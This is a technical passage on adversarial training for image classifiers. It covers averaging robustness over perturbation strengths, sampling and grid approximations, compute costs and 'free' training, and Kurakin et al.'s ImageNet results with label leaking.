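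Fixed-strength training at ε multiplies the clean loss by exp(ε‖a‖<sub>*</sub>) instead. For any given weights, the average over strengths thus equals the loss at one particular strength:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{eq}}=\frac{1}{\|a\|_*}\log\frac{e^{E\|a\|_*}-1}{E\|a\|_*}$$

This equivalent strength is close to E/2 when the weights are small and approaches E as they grow. If E‖a‖<sub>*</sub> is 2, it is about 0.58E, or 4.6/255 for E = 8/255. It is always above the middle of the range because the loss rises more and more steeply with ε, so strong attacks affect the average more than weak ones even when all strengths count equally.

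If we switch to the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−z)), the worst case still has a formula, but its integral is no longer an elementary function. A computer can evaluate that integral to high accuracy almost instantly. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, note that exact worst-case optimisation is tractable only for losses with special structure, such as a simple convex function of a linear function. Both of these examples have that structure.

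### Deep networks make the inner maximum hard

Even for deep networks, the integral is over a single number, the strength, whether the image has 3,072 entries or several million. The function being averaged never decreases as strength increases. A finite set of strengths can approximate such an integral, with an error that depends on their number and placement.

Finding the function's value at even one strength is difficult. For a CIFAR-10 image, this requires maximizing the loss over a 3,072-dimensional box. The loss of a deep network is generally not concave within the box, so it can have many local peaks, and an attack such as PGD may stop at one that isn't the highest. The loss it finds is then a lower bound on the worst case. Averaging such values over strengths also underestimates the integral, however finely the strengths are spaced.

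Each image also needs a new search as the parameters change, so training for 200 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images requires ten million inner maximisations, even with only one strength per image in each epoch.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that exactly verifying even simple properties of networks with ReLUs is NP-complete. No algorithm can therefore solve all cases efficiently unless every problem in the large class NP has an efficient solution. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we know which units are passing values on and which are returning zero, the network becomes linear and is straightforward to check over a box. But n units have up to 2ⁿ such combinations.

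Some networks can still be verified despite the worst-case hardness. The Reluplex solver postpones decisions about individual units and can often skip many of them. It proved properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, while earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. Image classifiers are far larger. The first layer of a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 alone has 65,536 ReLUs, and training would require running the solver again after every update.

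An exact verifier would make the integral easy to compute for the 0-1 loss. It could first test whether any perturbation within E/2 causes a mistake, then keep halving the interval that contains the margin. Ten tests would locate any margin below E to within about a thousandth of E, and the margin determines the 0-1 loss at every strength. Computing the average over strengths is therefore only slightly harder than verifying the network at a few of them.

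### Replacing the radius with a penalty

Sinha and colleagues make the inner problem easier by removing the fixed limit on the perturbation. The attacker may change the input by any amount but pays a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. With an L2 penalty, the loss for one example becomes

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta)=\max_\delta\Big\{L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2\Big\}$$

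The number γ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original image. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most K times the distance moved. The loss then curves upwards by at most K in any direction, and the penalty subtracts γ from that curvature. If γ is larger than K, the expression in brackets curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent approaches quickly.

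This only works for small to moderate amounts of robustness. At the maximum, the size of the perturbation equals the size of the loss gradient there divided by γ, so a large γ keeps the perturbed image close to the original. The smoothness condition also excludes ReLUs, because their slope changes abruptly at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that the penalised problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and they recommend smooth alternatives such as exponential linear units. Their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training. They also prove that, when γ is large enough, training approaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, but this point need not be the best solution.

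A short derivation connects the penalty to the range of strengths. Suppose the attacker first chooses a strength ε and then finds the worst perturbation within it. With strengths measured in the L2 norm, the penalised loss is

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta)=\max_{\varepsilon\ge0}\Big\{M_\theta(\varepsilon)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

The penalty therefore selects one strength for each image instead of averaging over strengths, much like methods that fit the strength to each input. The selected strength is the one beyond which the penalty would increase by more than the loss.

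The formula also gives an upper bound on the integrated objective. At every ε, the worst-case loss is at most φ<sub>γ</sub> plus γε²/2. Averaging uniformly from 0 to E gives

$$\frac{1}{E}\int_0^E M_\theta(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon\ \le\ \phi_\gamma(\theta)+\frac{\gamma E^2}{6}$$

Solving one penalised problem thus gives an upper bound on the average over the whole range, whereas PGD gives only a lower bound. The upper bound holds for any γ, but φ<sub>γ</sub> is easy to compute only when γ exceeds K. For a deep network, K may be very large, and the last term can then make the upper bound too loose to be useful.

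### Averaging over perturbations inside one ball

Some researchers average over the perturbations within a ball of fixed size. (A ball is the set of perturbations up to a given norm, which for L-infinity is a box.) Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, draw perturbations δ from a distribution μ and define the measure

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

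With q = 1, this is the average loss under random perturbations. As q grows, high losses count for more, and in the limit only the worst perturbation matters, which is the one a perfect attacker would choose. The size of the ball does not change with q.

This integral has as many dimensions as the image. Simple random sampling works badly for large q because it rarely lands in the small regions where the loss is high. Rice and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the ball in steps that gradually concentrate in those regions. They found that training this way takes a lot of computation because each estimate needs many samples, and each sample needs several gradient steps.

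In *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) also average over perturbed inputs, giving more weight to those with a high loss that lie close to the original. They can't compute this average exactly either, so they approximate it using gradient steps with added random noise. A parameter also called γ controls how far the samples spread, and they compare setting it to setting the radius in PGD.

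A related measure, probabilistic robustness, is the probability that a random perturbation leaves the model's answer correct. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can't be lower than robust accuracy for the same ball, because robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if even one perturbation fools the model. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that an image has a margin of 7/255 and that only a tiny part of the box at 8/255 contains perturbations that fool the model. Its probabilistic robustness at 8/255 is then close to 100%, while its robust accuracy there is zero. Its robust accuracy averaged over strengths up to 8/255 is 87.5%.

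Sampling uniformly from the largest box doesn't approximate an average over strengths. In 3,072 dimensions, the chance that every entry of a random perturbation stays below 99% of the limit is less than one in 20 trillion. Nearly all samples therefore have almost the full L-infinity size, and hardly any of them are the worst perturbation of that size.

Training against the worst case usually also improves resistance to random perturbations. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on seven datasets and found that adversarial training in most cases gave better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. These specialized methods kept higher clean accuracy but were weaker against deliberate attacks.

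## Approximating the average with finitely many strengths, and the cost

Training against every strength from 0 to E would require infinitely many inner maximisations for each image. Developers can approximate the average with finitely many strengths by attacking each image either at every strength on a fixed grid or at one strength drawn at random.

### Two training algorithms

The grid method starts from N chosen strengths, each with a weight, where the weights add up to 1. One training step on a batch of images runs as follows.

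1. Attack every image separately at each of the N strengths, for example with PGD.
2. Compute the loss on all N versions of each image, multiply each loss by the weight of its strength, and add up the results.
3. Average these sums over the batch and update the parameters once.

The random method needs only the strength distribution w(ε).

1. Draw a strength from w(ε), either one for each image or one for the whole batch.
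2. Attack each image once, within the strength drawn for it.
3. Average the losses over the batch and update the parameters.

The random method doesn't multiply the losses by weights, because it already draws strengths with a high weight more often. It can also draw its strengths from a grid, as Hou and Liu do.

If the attack is perfect, the loss at a strength between two grid points is at most the loss at the higher one, because the worst-case loss never falls as ε grows. For example, the loss at 3/255 is at most the loss at 4/255. This bound isn't guaranteed when the attack is weak. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe a model trained with a one-step attack at a fixed strength. Its accuracy under that attack was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, which they call "epsilon overfitting".

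### Why one random strength can be enough

Let δ*(ε) be the exact worst perturbation at strength ε. Under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, mentioned in the first section, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient with δ*(ε) held fixed. This gradient is well defined only if a single perturbation attains the maximum. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, prove a similar result for an attacker who chooses a distribution of perturbations inside one box. They note that ReLUs break the smoothness condition only at isolated points, which researchers usually assume is harmless.

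Applying the theorem at every strength gives the gradient of the integrated objective for one image:

$$\nabla_\theta\int_0^E w(\varepsilon)\,M_\theta(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim w}\Big[\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta^*(\varepsilon),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the average gradient that the random method computes. A single draw may be far from this average, but the errors cancel over many draws, so the estimate is unbiased. Training already relies on this property when it uses a small random batch of images instead of the whole dataset.

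The argument fails when PGD misses the worst perturbation. Suppose the loss PGD finds at strength ε falls short of the maximum by s(ε). The average over many random draws then approaches

$$\int_0^E w(\varepsilon)\,\big(M_\theta(\varepsilon)-s(\varepsilon)\big)\,d\varepsilon$$

Drawing more strengths doesn't remove this shortfall, and neither does using a finer grid. The parameter gradient is also wrong, because training computes it at the wrong perturbation. If s(ε) is larger for strong attacks than for weak ones, strong attacks also have less influence on training than they should, given their weights.

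The shortfall can easily depend on the strength when PGD uses the same settings at every strength, such as the seven steps of 2/255 from the first section. In a box of 1/255, each step is as wide as the whole box, so PGD jumps between corners and never tests a point inside. In a box of 16/255, seven steps cover only 14/255, so a value that starts at one edge can't reach the middle.

Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, measured how the best step size for an attack changes with its strength. They attacked a network that recognises human actions in UCF101, a collection of 13,320 videos, at strengths ε from 1 to 12. The step size that gave the highest loss was close to 0.2(ε + 1), which is 1 at strength 4 and 1.8 at strength 8. Much smaller steps gave a very weak attack. They therefore set the step size separately for each strength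 when training over several.

But a stronger attack during training doesn't always produce a better model. At a training strength of 8, their network reached only 28.8% clean accuracy and 13.9% robust accuracy with the step size that gave the strongest attack. With a step size of 8, which gives a weaker attack, it reached 64.1% clean and 23.3% robust accuracy. Removing the shortfall brings training closer to the stated objective, but these results are a reason to check whether it also improves the model.

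### A worked example

The linear classifier from the previous section makes it possible to compare the approximations with an exact answer. Measure ε in units of 1/255, and suppose that an image has z = 2 and that the weights have a dual norm of 0.25. The worst-case loss is then

$$M(\varepsilon)=e^{-2+0.25\varepsilon}$$

It rises from 0.135 at strength 0 to 1 at strength 8. Its exact average over this range, with uniform weighting, is 0.432. The table shows the approximations of this average that different grids give.

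| Grid | Weights | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 (midpoints) | equal | 0.428 | −0.004 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 (right endpoints) | equal | 0.549 | +0.117 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | equal | 0.380 | −0.052 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | by spacing | 0.460 | +0.028 |

Both evenly spaced grids require four attacks, but the midpoints are far more accurate. When loss rises with strength, each midpoint has lower losses on one side and higher losses on the other, so the errors nearly cancel. Each right endpoint has the highest loss in its interval, so using right endpoints always overestimates the average.

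The grid 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 with equal weights approximates a different weighting. It puts 60% of the weight on strengths of 2/255 or less, which make up a quarter of the range. Adding more strengths in the same pattern wouldn't bring its average to 0.432. Drawing at random from this grid doesn't help either, since the expected value is still 0.380. With Hou and Liu's setting M = 4, which leaves half of the training images clean, the average falls to 0.288.

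Weighting the same five strengths by their spacing approximates a uniform average. The trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points of the curve with straight lines, gives weights of 1/16, 1/8, 3/16, 3/8 and 1/4. The estimate is now slightly too high because the curve lies below the straight lines.

The weights can change which model looks best. In Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, the model trained at 4/255 has the highest equally weighted accuracy of the fixed-strength models, 70.6% compared with 69.8% for the one trained at 8/255. Weighting the same accuracies by the spacing between strengths puts the 8/255 model ahead, 64.9% to 64.5%. The undefended model drops from 32.4% to 14.9% because nearly all of its accuracy is at strengths below 2/255. The equally weighted average is a legitimate objective for a developer who expects mostly weak attacks, but it isn't the average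 over the range from 0 to 8/255.

Random draws from the whole range have no grid error, but they are noisy. In the worked example, the loss at one random strength has a standard deviation of 0.242, more than half the average. Averaging four independent draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.121, and averaging 128 reduces it to 0.021. Reducing it to the error of the four midpoints would take about 2,900 draws.

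That comparison makes random draws look worse than they are for training, because a grid's error is the same at every step, while the random errors change sign from step to step and partly cancel.

### How quickly the grid error shrinks

The error of a grid depends on how steep the curve is between grid points. Suppose that M(ε) is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L for each unit of strength. Divide the range from 0 to E into N intervals of width h = E/N and use the loss at the right end of each. At a distance t below the right end, the true loss is lower by at most Lt. The error in the area over one interval is therefore at most

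$$\int_0^h Lt\,dt=\frac{Lh^2}{2}$$

The total error over N intervals is at most E²L/(2N) in the integral, or EL/(2N) in the average. Doubling the number of strengths halves both bounds.

In the worked example, the curve is steepest at strength 8, where its slope is L = 0.25. With four right endpoints, the error in the average is at most 0.25, and the actual error is 0.117. With midpoints, no strength is further than h/2 from a grid point, which halves the bound to 0.125. The actual error is much smaller, at 0.004, because errors on the two sides of each midpoint cancel, which the bound does not take into account.

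Another bound avoids L, which is hard to find for a deep network. Since the curve never falls, right endpoints overestimate the average and left endpoints underestimate it. The two estimates use the same strengths except that one includes E and the other includes 0, so they differ by

$$\frac{M(E)-M(0)}{N}$$

The error of either estimate is at most this difference, which is 0.216 in the example. The bound also holds for the 0-1 loss, which isn't Lipschitz because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the margin. N strengths therefore determine an image's average robust accuracy to within 1/N.

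Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, derived an error bound for an evaluation score that they call adversarial hypervolume. The score is the area under a curve of the model's confidence in the correct label against perturbation strength, with the confidence measured on the worst perturbation found. Their bound on the error in the integral, E²L/N, is correct but twice the one derived above, because they bound the error in each interval by Lh² when integrating gives Lh²/2.

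They also measured the error for an adversarially trained model, using L2 perturbations and up to 20 strengths. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/N and became negligible beyond about 10 strengths, so they divide the range into 10 equal intervals in their main evaluations. For L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, the range extends up to 8/255.

Guo and colleagues didn't know the true integral, so they used the 20-strength score instead. This makes the errors look smaller than they are. If the true error is c/N, the error relative to the 20-strength score is c/N − c/20. At N = 10 that is half the true error, and at N = 20 it is zero by construction. They also fitted L to the measured errors, so the match between their theoretical curve and the data confirms the 1/N shape but not the size of the bound.

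The measurement concerns an evaluation score for a finished model, so it doesn't show that 10 strengths are enough, or necessary, for training. The paper's own training method raises the strength from epoch to epoch and doesn't use this grid. Training depends on the loss's gradient with respect to the parameters, and this gradient can vary more across strengths than the score does. When the worst perturbation changes abruptly between two strengths, the loss stays continuous but its gradient can jump.

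Even in the smooth worked example, the midpoints and right endpoints approximate the average derivative less accurately than the average loss. With z fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to the dual norm of the weights is ε exp(−2 + 0.25ε), which averages 2.27 over the range. The four midpoints underestimate the average derivative by 2.6% and the average loss by 1.0%, while the right endpoints overestimate them by 49% and 27%. The derivative at a single randomly drawn strength has a standard deviation of 2.19, almost as large as its average.

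### One strength per image or per batch

When a training step uses one random strength for the whole batch, the noise from that draw doesn't average out across images. Drawing a strength separately for each image mixes weak and strong attacks in the same update. A stratified draw spreads the strengths more evenly. With 128 images, it divides the range into 128 equal intervals, draws one strength from each, and assigns them to the images in random order.

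The noise in the batch average comes from several sources. Let V<sub>x</sub> be the variance between images after averaging each one over strengths, V<sub>ε</sub> the variance between strengths after averaging over images, and V<sub>xε</sub> the remaining variance, which arises because some images react more to strength than others do. For a batch of B images, the variance of the average loss is then:

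- V<sub>ε</sub> + (V<sub>x</sub> + V<sub>xε</sub>)/B with one draw per batch
- (V<sub>x</sub> + V<sub>ε</sub> + V<sub>xε</sub>)/B with one draw per image
- about (V<sub>x</sub> + V<sub>xε</sub>)/B with stratified draws
- V<sub>x</sub>/B if every image faces all the strengths

The same formulas apply to each entry of the parameter gradient. The next table gives standard deviations for the worked example with B = 128. In the middle column, all images have the loss curve used above. In the last column, half of the images have losses 50% below that curve and half have losses 50% above it, so the average is still 0.432.

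| Method | Identical images | Two kinds of images |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per batch | 0.242 | 0.243 |
| One draw per image | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| Stratified draws | 0.0002 | 0.022 |
| All strengths on every image | 0 | 0.019 |

Drawing a separate strength for each image removes most of the noise without extra computation. Stratifying the draws works almost perfectly when the images are identical, but is only moderately better than drawing independently when there are two kinds of images. Attacking every image at all strengths then reduces the noise only a little further, because most of what remains comes from the choice of images.

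These formulas assume that each image's loss is independent of the rest of the batch. Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, breaks this assumption. It rescales a network's internal values by their mean and spread over the batch, so an image's loss also depends on the strengths drawn for the other images. When all images in a batch are attacked at the same strength, the network computes the mean and spread from attacks of that strength alone.

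The noise may also depend on the strength. Liu and colleagues found that gradients are more scattered at large strengths, which makes training more sensitive to the learning rate. Since sampled-strength training uses the same learning rate for weak and strong attacks, a rate that suits a strength of 1/255 may be too high at 8/255.

Drawing one strength per batch is still simpler, because all images in the batch share the same strength and step size. Kinfu and Vidal use this method with strengths 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Every 10 epochs, they measure the model's loss at each strength and make the probability of drawing that strength proportional to the loss, so that strengths on which the model does badly come up more often.

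This changes the objective by giving more weight to strong attacks, which have the highest loss. In the worked example with strengths 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the rule would draw strength 8 43% of the time and strength 0 6% of the time. A developer could keep the original objective by using importance weighting, which multiplies each loss by its intended probability and divides it by the probability actually used. Kinfu and Vidal omit this correction because they want the model to train more on its weaknesses.

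Their results are consistent with this shift towards strong attacks. The table compares their method with training at a fixed strength of 8. Both use a PGD step size equal to the strength.

| Training | Clean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Random draws from 0 to 12 | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% |

The random draws raise accuracy by about five points against attacks of strength 12 and 15, but lower clean accuracy by almost ten. The runs with random draws also use a higher maximum strength, which could account for some of the change.

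### Counting the passes through the network

Attacks account for most of the compute used in adversarial training. Each PGD step requires a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient, and so does each parameter update. With 10-step PGD, an update therefore takes 11 forward-backward passes per image, 10 of them for the attack.

Using every strength in the grid 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 takes 45 passes, with 11 for each of the four attacked strengths and one for strength 0, which needs no attack. Training five separate specialists for the same number of epochs takes as many passes, but this method produces a single model. Drawing one strength uniformly from the grid takes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 11 = 9 passes on average, fewer than the 11 for training at a fixed nonzero strength, because a fifth of the images stay clean. A draw from the continuous range is almost never exactly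 zero, so it takes 11 passes.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports training times that can be used to convert these counts into rough time estimates. A wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with adversarial training using seven PGD steps. That is about seven times as long, slightly less than the factor of eight expected from the number of passes. The other times in the next table are estimates calculated from these two.

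| Training | Passes per image, 10 PGD steps | Minutes, 7 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 780 (measured) |
| One fixed strength | 11 | 5,418 (measured) |
| Full grid 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 45 | about 22,450 |
| One uniform draw from the grid | 9 | about 4,490 |
| One draw, half of the images clean | 6 | about 3,100 |

The full grid would take more than 15 days on the same hardware, while drawing one strength per image would take about three days. The estimates assume that the program skips the attack on clean images. This happens automatically with one draw per batch, but with one draw per image, the program has to separate the clean images from the others first, or it will waste passes on perturbations that must stay at zero.

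Attacks at different strengths don't depend on each other, so a computer with enough memory can run them at the same time, which saves time but not computation. Dong and colleagues faced a similar increase in computation when they used several random samples for each gradient in their attack. With k samples, training took about k times as long as with PGD. They then trained a second network to produce a distribution of perturbations for any image directly, instead of optimising one for each image from scratch.

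Drawing one strength at random means each update takes less computation but provides somewhat less information. Over 200 epochs, a uniform draw from five strengths trains on each image about 40 times at each strength, compared with 200 times for the full grid. But with the same number of passes as the full grid, the random method could run for five times as many epochs and make five times as many parameter updates. This favours random draws unless the noise from sampling the strengths seriously disturbs training.

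### Reusing one attack at several strengths

Running a separate attack at each strength on the grid repeats some work. The box at 8/255 contains the one at 4/255, so the attack at 8/255 can start from the perturbation found at 4/255. If each attack keeps the best perturbation found so far, the measured loss can't fall as the strength rises, just as the true worst-case loss can't.

Suppose PGD takes 10 steps at 1/255 and then five more at each of 2, 4 and 8/255. The grid now takes 30 passes instead of 45, including the five update passes. However, all the attacks explore the same region. The best perturbation in a small box may lead to a poor local peak in a larger box, where a fresh random start might have found a higher peak.

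Working from large to small takes even less compute. PGD can attack once at 8/255, and the program can then clip the perturbation to 4/255, 2/255 and 1/255. This takes 15 passes, 10 for the attack and five for the updates. For a linear classifier with an L-infinity limit, clipping gives the exact worst perturbation at each strength, because the attack pushes each value to the limit in the same direction at every strength. For a deep network, the direction that does the most damage at 8/255 may be harmless at 1/255. Training would then underestimate how vulnerable the model is, especially to weak attacks.

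Some published attacks step through boxes or balls of increasing size, but they do so to find a suitable strength for each image. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) starts at a minimum strength and multiplies it by a constant factor until the attack succeeds or the strength reaches a maximum. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a search that starts at zero and raises the strength in equal increments, running K steps of PGD after each increase, until the loss is high enough.

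The second paper warns that starting from zero makes the search slow. With K = 10 and increments of 1/255, reaching 8/255 would take 80 passes, twice as many as the four separate attacks on the grid 1, 2, 4, 8. Both methods train only on the final perturbation from the search. A developer who wanted the average over strengths could train on the perturbation from every stage, which would take one more pass for each.

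Using fewer PGD steps at small strengths could also reduce computation. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is often nearly linear in a small box, so a few steps may come close to the maximum. With one, two, five and 10 steps at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, the grid would take 23 passes. Varying the number of steps would be another reason for the shortfall from the maximum to differ by strength, and a developer would have to check that shortfall with longer attacks.

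### Reusing gradients in "free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training needs no separate attack passes. One backward pass computes the gradients with respect to both the parameters and the image, which takes little more computation than the parameter gradient alone. The method uses the parameter gradient to update the network and the image gradient to update the perturbation.

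A single pass improves the perturbation by only one step, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row. Each repetition updates the parameters and moves the perturbation by the full ε, clipping it back to the box if it leaves. The next batch starts from the previous batch's final perturbation. To keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training, the method divides the number of epochs by m.

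On CIFAR-10 with m = 8 repetitions, training took 785 minutes, five more than ordinary training. The model reached 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The model trained with seven PGD steps reached 87.25% and 45.84%, but took almost seven times as long to train. Reducing m to 2 lowered robust accuracy to 33.92%, while raising it to 10 lowered clean accuracy to 83.94%. The method also trained a robust ImageNet model in about two days on four graphics processors, where earlier work had used 53 or more.

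YOPO, another method from 2019, also reduces the computation PGD requires. Its best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.98%, and Shafahi and colleagues reached 48.03% with the same network and batch size. Later work mostly trained models on one-step attacks, which is fast, but these models can suddenly lose their robustness to PGD.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, reuses the gradient from the parameter update to avoid such failures. It compares the image gradient before the attack step with the one from the update pass after it. If the two gradients agree, the loss is nearly linear and the next attack can take a long step. SORA shortens the step when they disagree, because this indicates that the loss is strongly curved. The comparison is available only after the update, so SORA applies it to the next batch, assuming that one update changes the network very little.

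The benefit depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used the longest permitted step, so the adjustment hardly mattered. On the tissue images of PathMNIST, it kept changing the step, and the model reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while two earlier one-step methods stayed below 2%. SORA also draws a random step length for each colour value, from zero up to the current maximum. This makes the perturbations more varied but isn't the same as drawing a random ε, because with thousands of values, at least a few will almost always get a step close to the maximum.

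Free training could be combined with random strengths by drawing a new ε at each repetition. When the strength falls, clipping would fit the old perturbation into the smaller box. When it rises from 1/255 to 8/255, a step of size 8/255 would move every value of the perturbation to at least 7/255 in the direction of its gradient. The perturbation would then come almost entirely from a single gradient, so a large increase in strength would remove most of the benefit of repeating the batch.

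## Random strengths with one-step attacks on ImageNet, 2016

Researchers drew the perturbation strength ε at random before PGD became the standard attack for training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used one-step attacks to extend adversarial training from small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. They observed that networks trained with a fixed ε "become robust only to that specific value", so they recommended drawing ε at random, independently for each training example.

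The paper gives no numbers for this observation. None of its tables compares a network trained at a fixed strength with one trained at random strengths, so readers can't tell how narrow the robustness was or how much randomizing the strength helped.

### The training set-up

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier developed at Google, on 50 machines that each processed a batch of 32 images. In every batch, 16 images stayed clean and 16 were replaced by attacked versions. Each attacked image counted only 0.3 times as much as a clean one:

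$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{16+0.3\cdot16}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}}L+0.3\sum_{\text{attacked}}L\Big)$$

They found it important to mix clean and attacked images in the same batch because the network used batch normalisation. All images were clean for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 training steps, which let many experiments start from the same partly trained network.

Their attack was a variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards a wrong class instead of away from the right one.

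1. Run the network on the clean image and find the class it considers least likely, y<sub>LL</sub>.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that class.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that makes the class more likely:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y_{LL})\big)$$

### The strength distribution

For each attacked image, Kurakin and colleagues drew a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, restricted to values between −16 and 16, and used its absolute value as the strength in units of 1/255. They report that this gave their best results, but not which other distributions they tried. The density is

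$$p(\varepsilon)=\frac{e^{-\varepsilon^2/128}}{\int_0^{16}e^{-t^2/128}\,dt},\qquad 0\le\varepsilon\le16$$

The probability density is highest at zero and about 7.4 times lower at 16. The mean strength is 5.8, compared with 8 for a uniform distribution over the same range. The next table shows how the draws are distributed and how much weight each range has in the training loss, including the clean images.

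| Strength (in 1/255) | Share of draws | Share if uniform | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | – | – | 76.9% |
| 0 to 4 | 40% | 25% | 9.3% |
| 4 to 8 | 31% | 25% | 7.2% |
| 8 to 12 | 19% | 25% | 4.4% |
| 12 to 16 | 9% | 25% | 2.1% |

In the integrated objective, the strength distribution puts 10/13 of its weight on zero and spreads the other 3/13 according to p(ε). The average strength, counting clean images as zero, is only 1.3/255. This weighting suits a developer who expects mostly clean images and occasional weak attacks.

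Giving attacked images less weight in the loss reduced accuracy more at high strengths than at low ones. With four attacked images per batch instead of 16, they made up 4% of the loss, and those with strengths above 12/255 made up less than half a percent. Accuracy under the training attack fell from 73.8% to 71.7% at 2/255 and from 75.4% to 65.8% at 16/255. Clean accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.3%. Attacking all 32 images in the batch lowered clean accuracy to 76.3% and gave almost no extra protection.

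### Nearly flat under one attack, near zero under another

Kurakin and colleagues tested their networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the one-step attack from training and an iterative version. The iterative attack works like PGD without the random start, moving towards the least likely class in steps of 1/255. It takes 5 steps at strength 4/255, 10 at 8/255 and 20 at 16/255. The table gives accuracies in percent. The iterative results come from a separate evaluation, so the clean accuracies differ slightly between the two attacks.

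| Training | Test attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One-step | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Adversarial | One-step | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary | Iterative | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial | Iterative | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy against the one-step attack by more than 40 points at every strength and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. It raised accuracy against the iterative attack by about six points at 2/255 and hardly at all at 8/255. Against repeated FGSM steps, which push the image away from the correct class, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (23.5% compared with 26.4% at 8/255).

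Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks. This took much more computation, lowered clean accuracy significantly and still didn't make the network robust. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues avoided ordinary FGSM because of an effect they call label leaking, in which a network classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones. A network that they trained and tested with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images attacked at 8/255.

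FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. For example, for a linear classifier with two classes and weights a, FGSM adds −ε sign(a) to every positive example and +ε sign(a) to every negative one. A more flexible model trained on such examples could learn to predict the label from the added pattern alone.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack uses the correct label, but incorrectly when it doesn't. Leaking disappeared with attacks that ignore the correct label, such as those that target the least-likely class, which is rarely the correct one and so reveals little about it. Leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are less predictable.

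Label leaking had gone unnoticed in earlier work. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST classifier from Goodfellow's 2014 paper, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Adversarial examples caused many more errors than that, so the overall accuracy looked plausible.

For testing, "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommends replacing the correct label in FGSM with the network's own prediction. Training with this version of FGSM helped much less than training with the least-likely-class attack. Accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 was 40.9% with the former and 76.2% with the latter, compared with 37.9% without adversarial training.

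### What a flat robustness curve shows

Under the one-step attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy rises from 73.5% at 2/255 to 74.5% at 8/255. Accuracy can't rise with perturbation strength under a perfect attack, and with 50,000 test images, a full point is too large a difference to be chance. Even without the iterative results, the rise shows that the attack missed successful perturbations, so these results can't be the network's true robustness curve.

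The iterative attacks found many adversarial examples that the one-step attack missed. The one-step results suggest an average robust accuracy of about 74% over strengths from 0 to 16/255, weighted uniformly, but the iterative results cap the true average at about 17%. The cap holds because accuracy between two tested strengths can't exceed the accuracy at the lower one.

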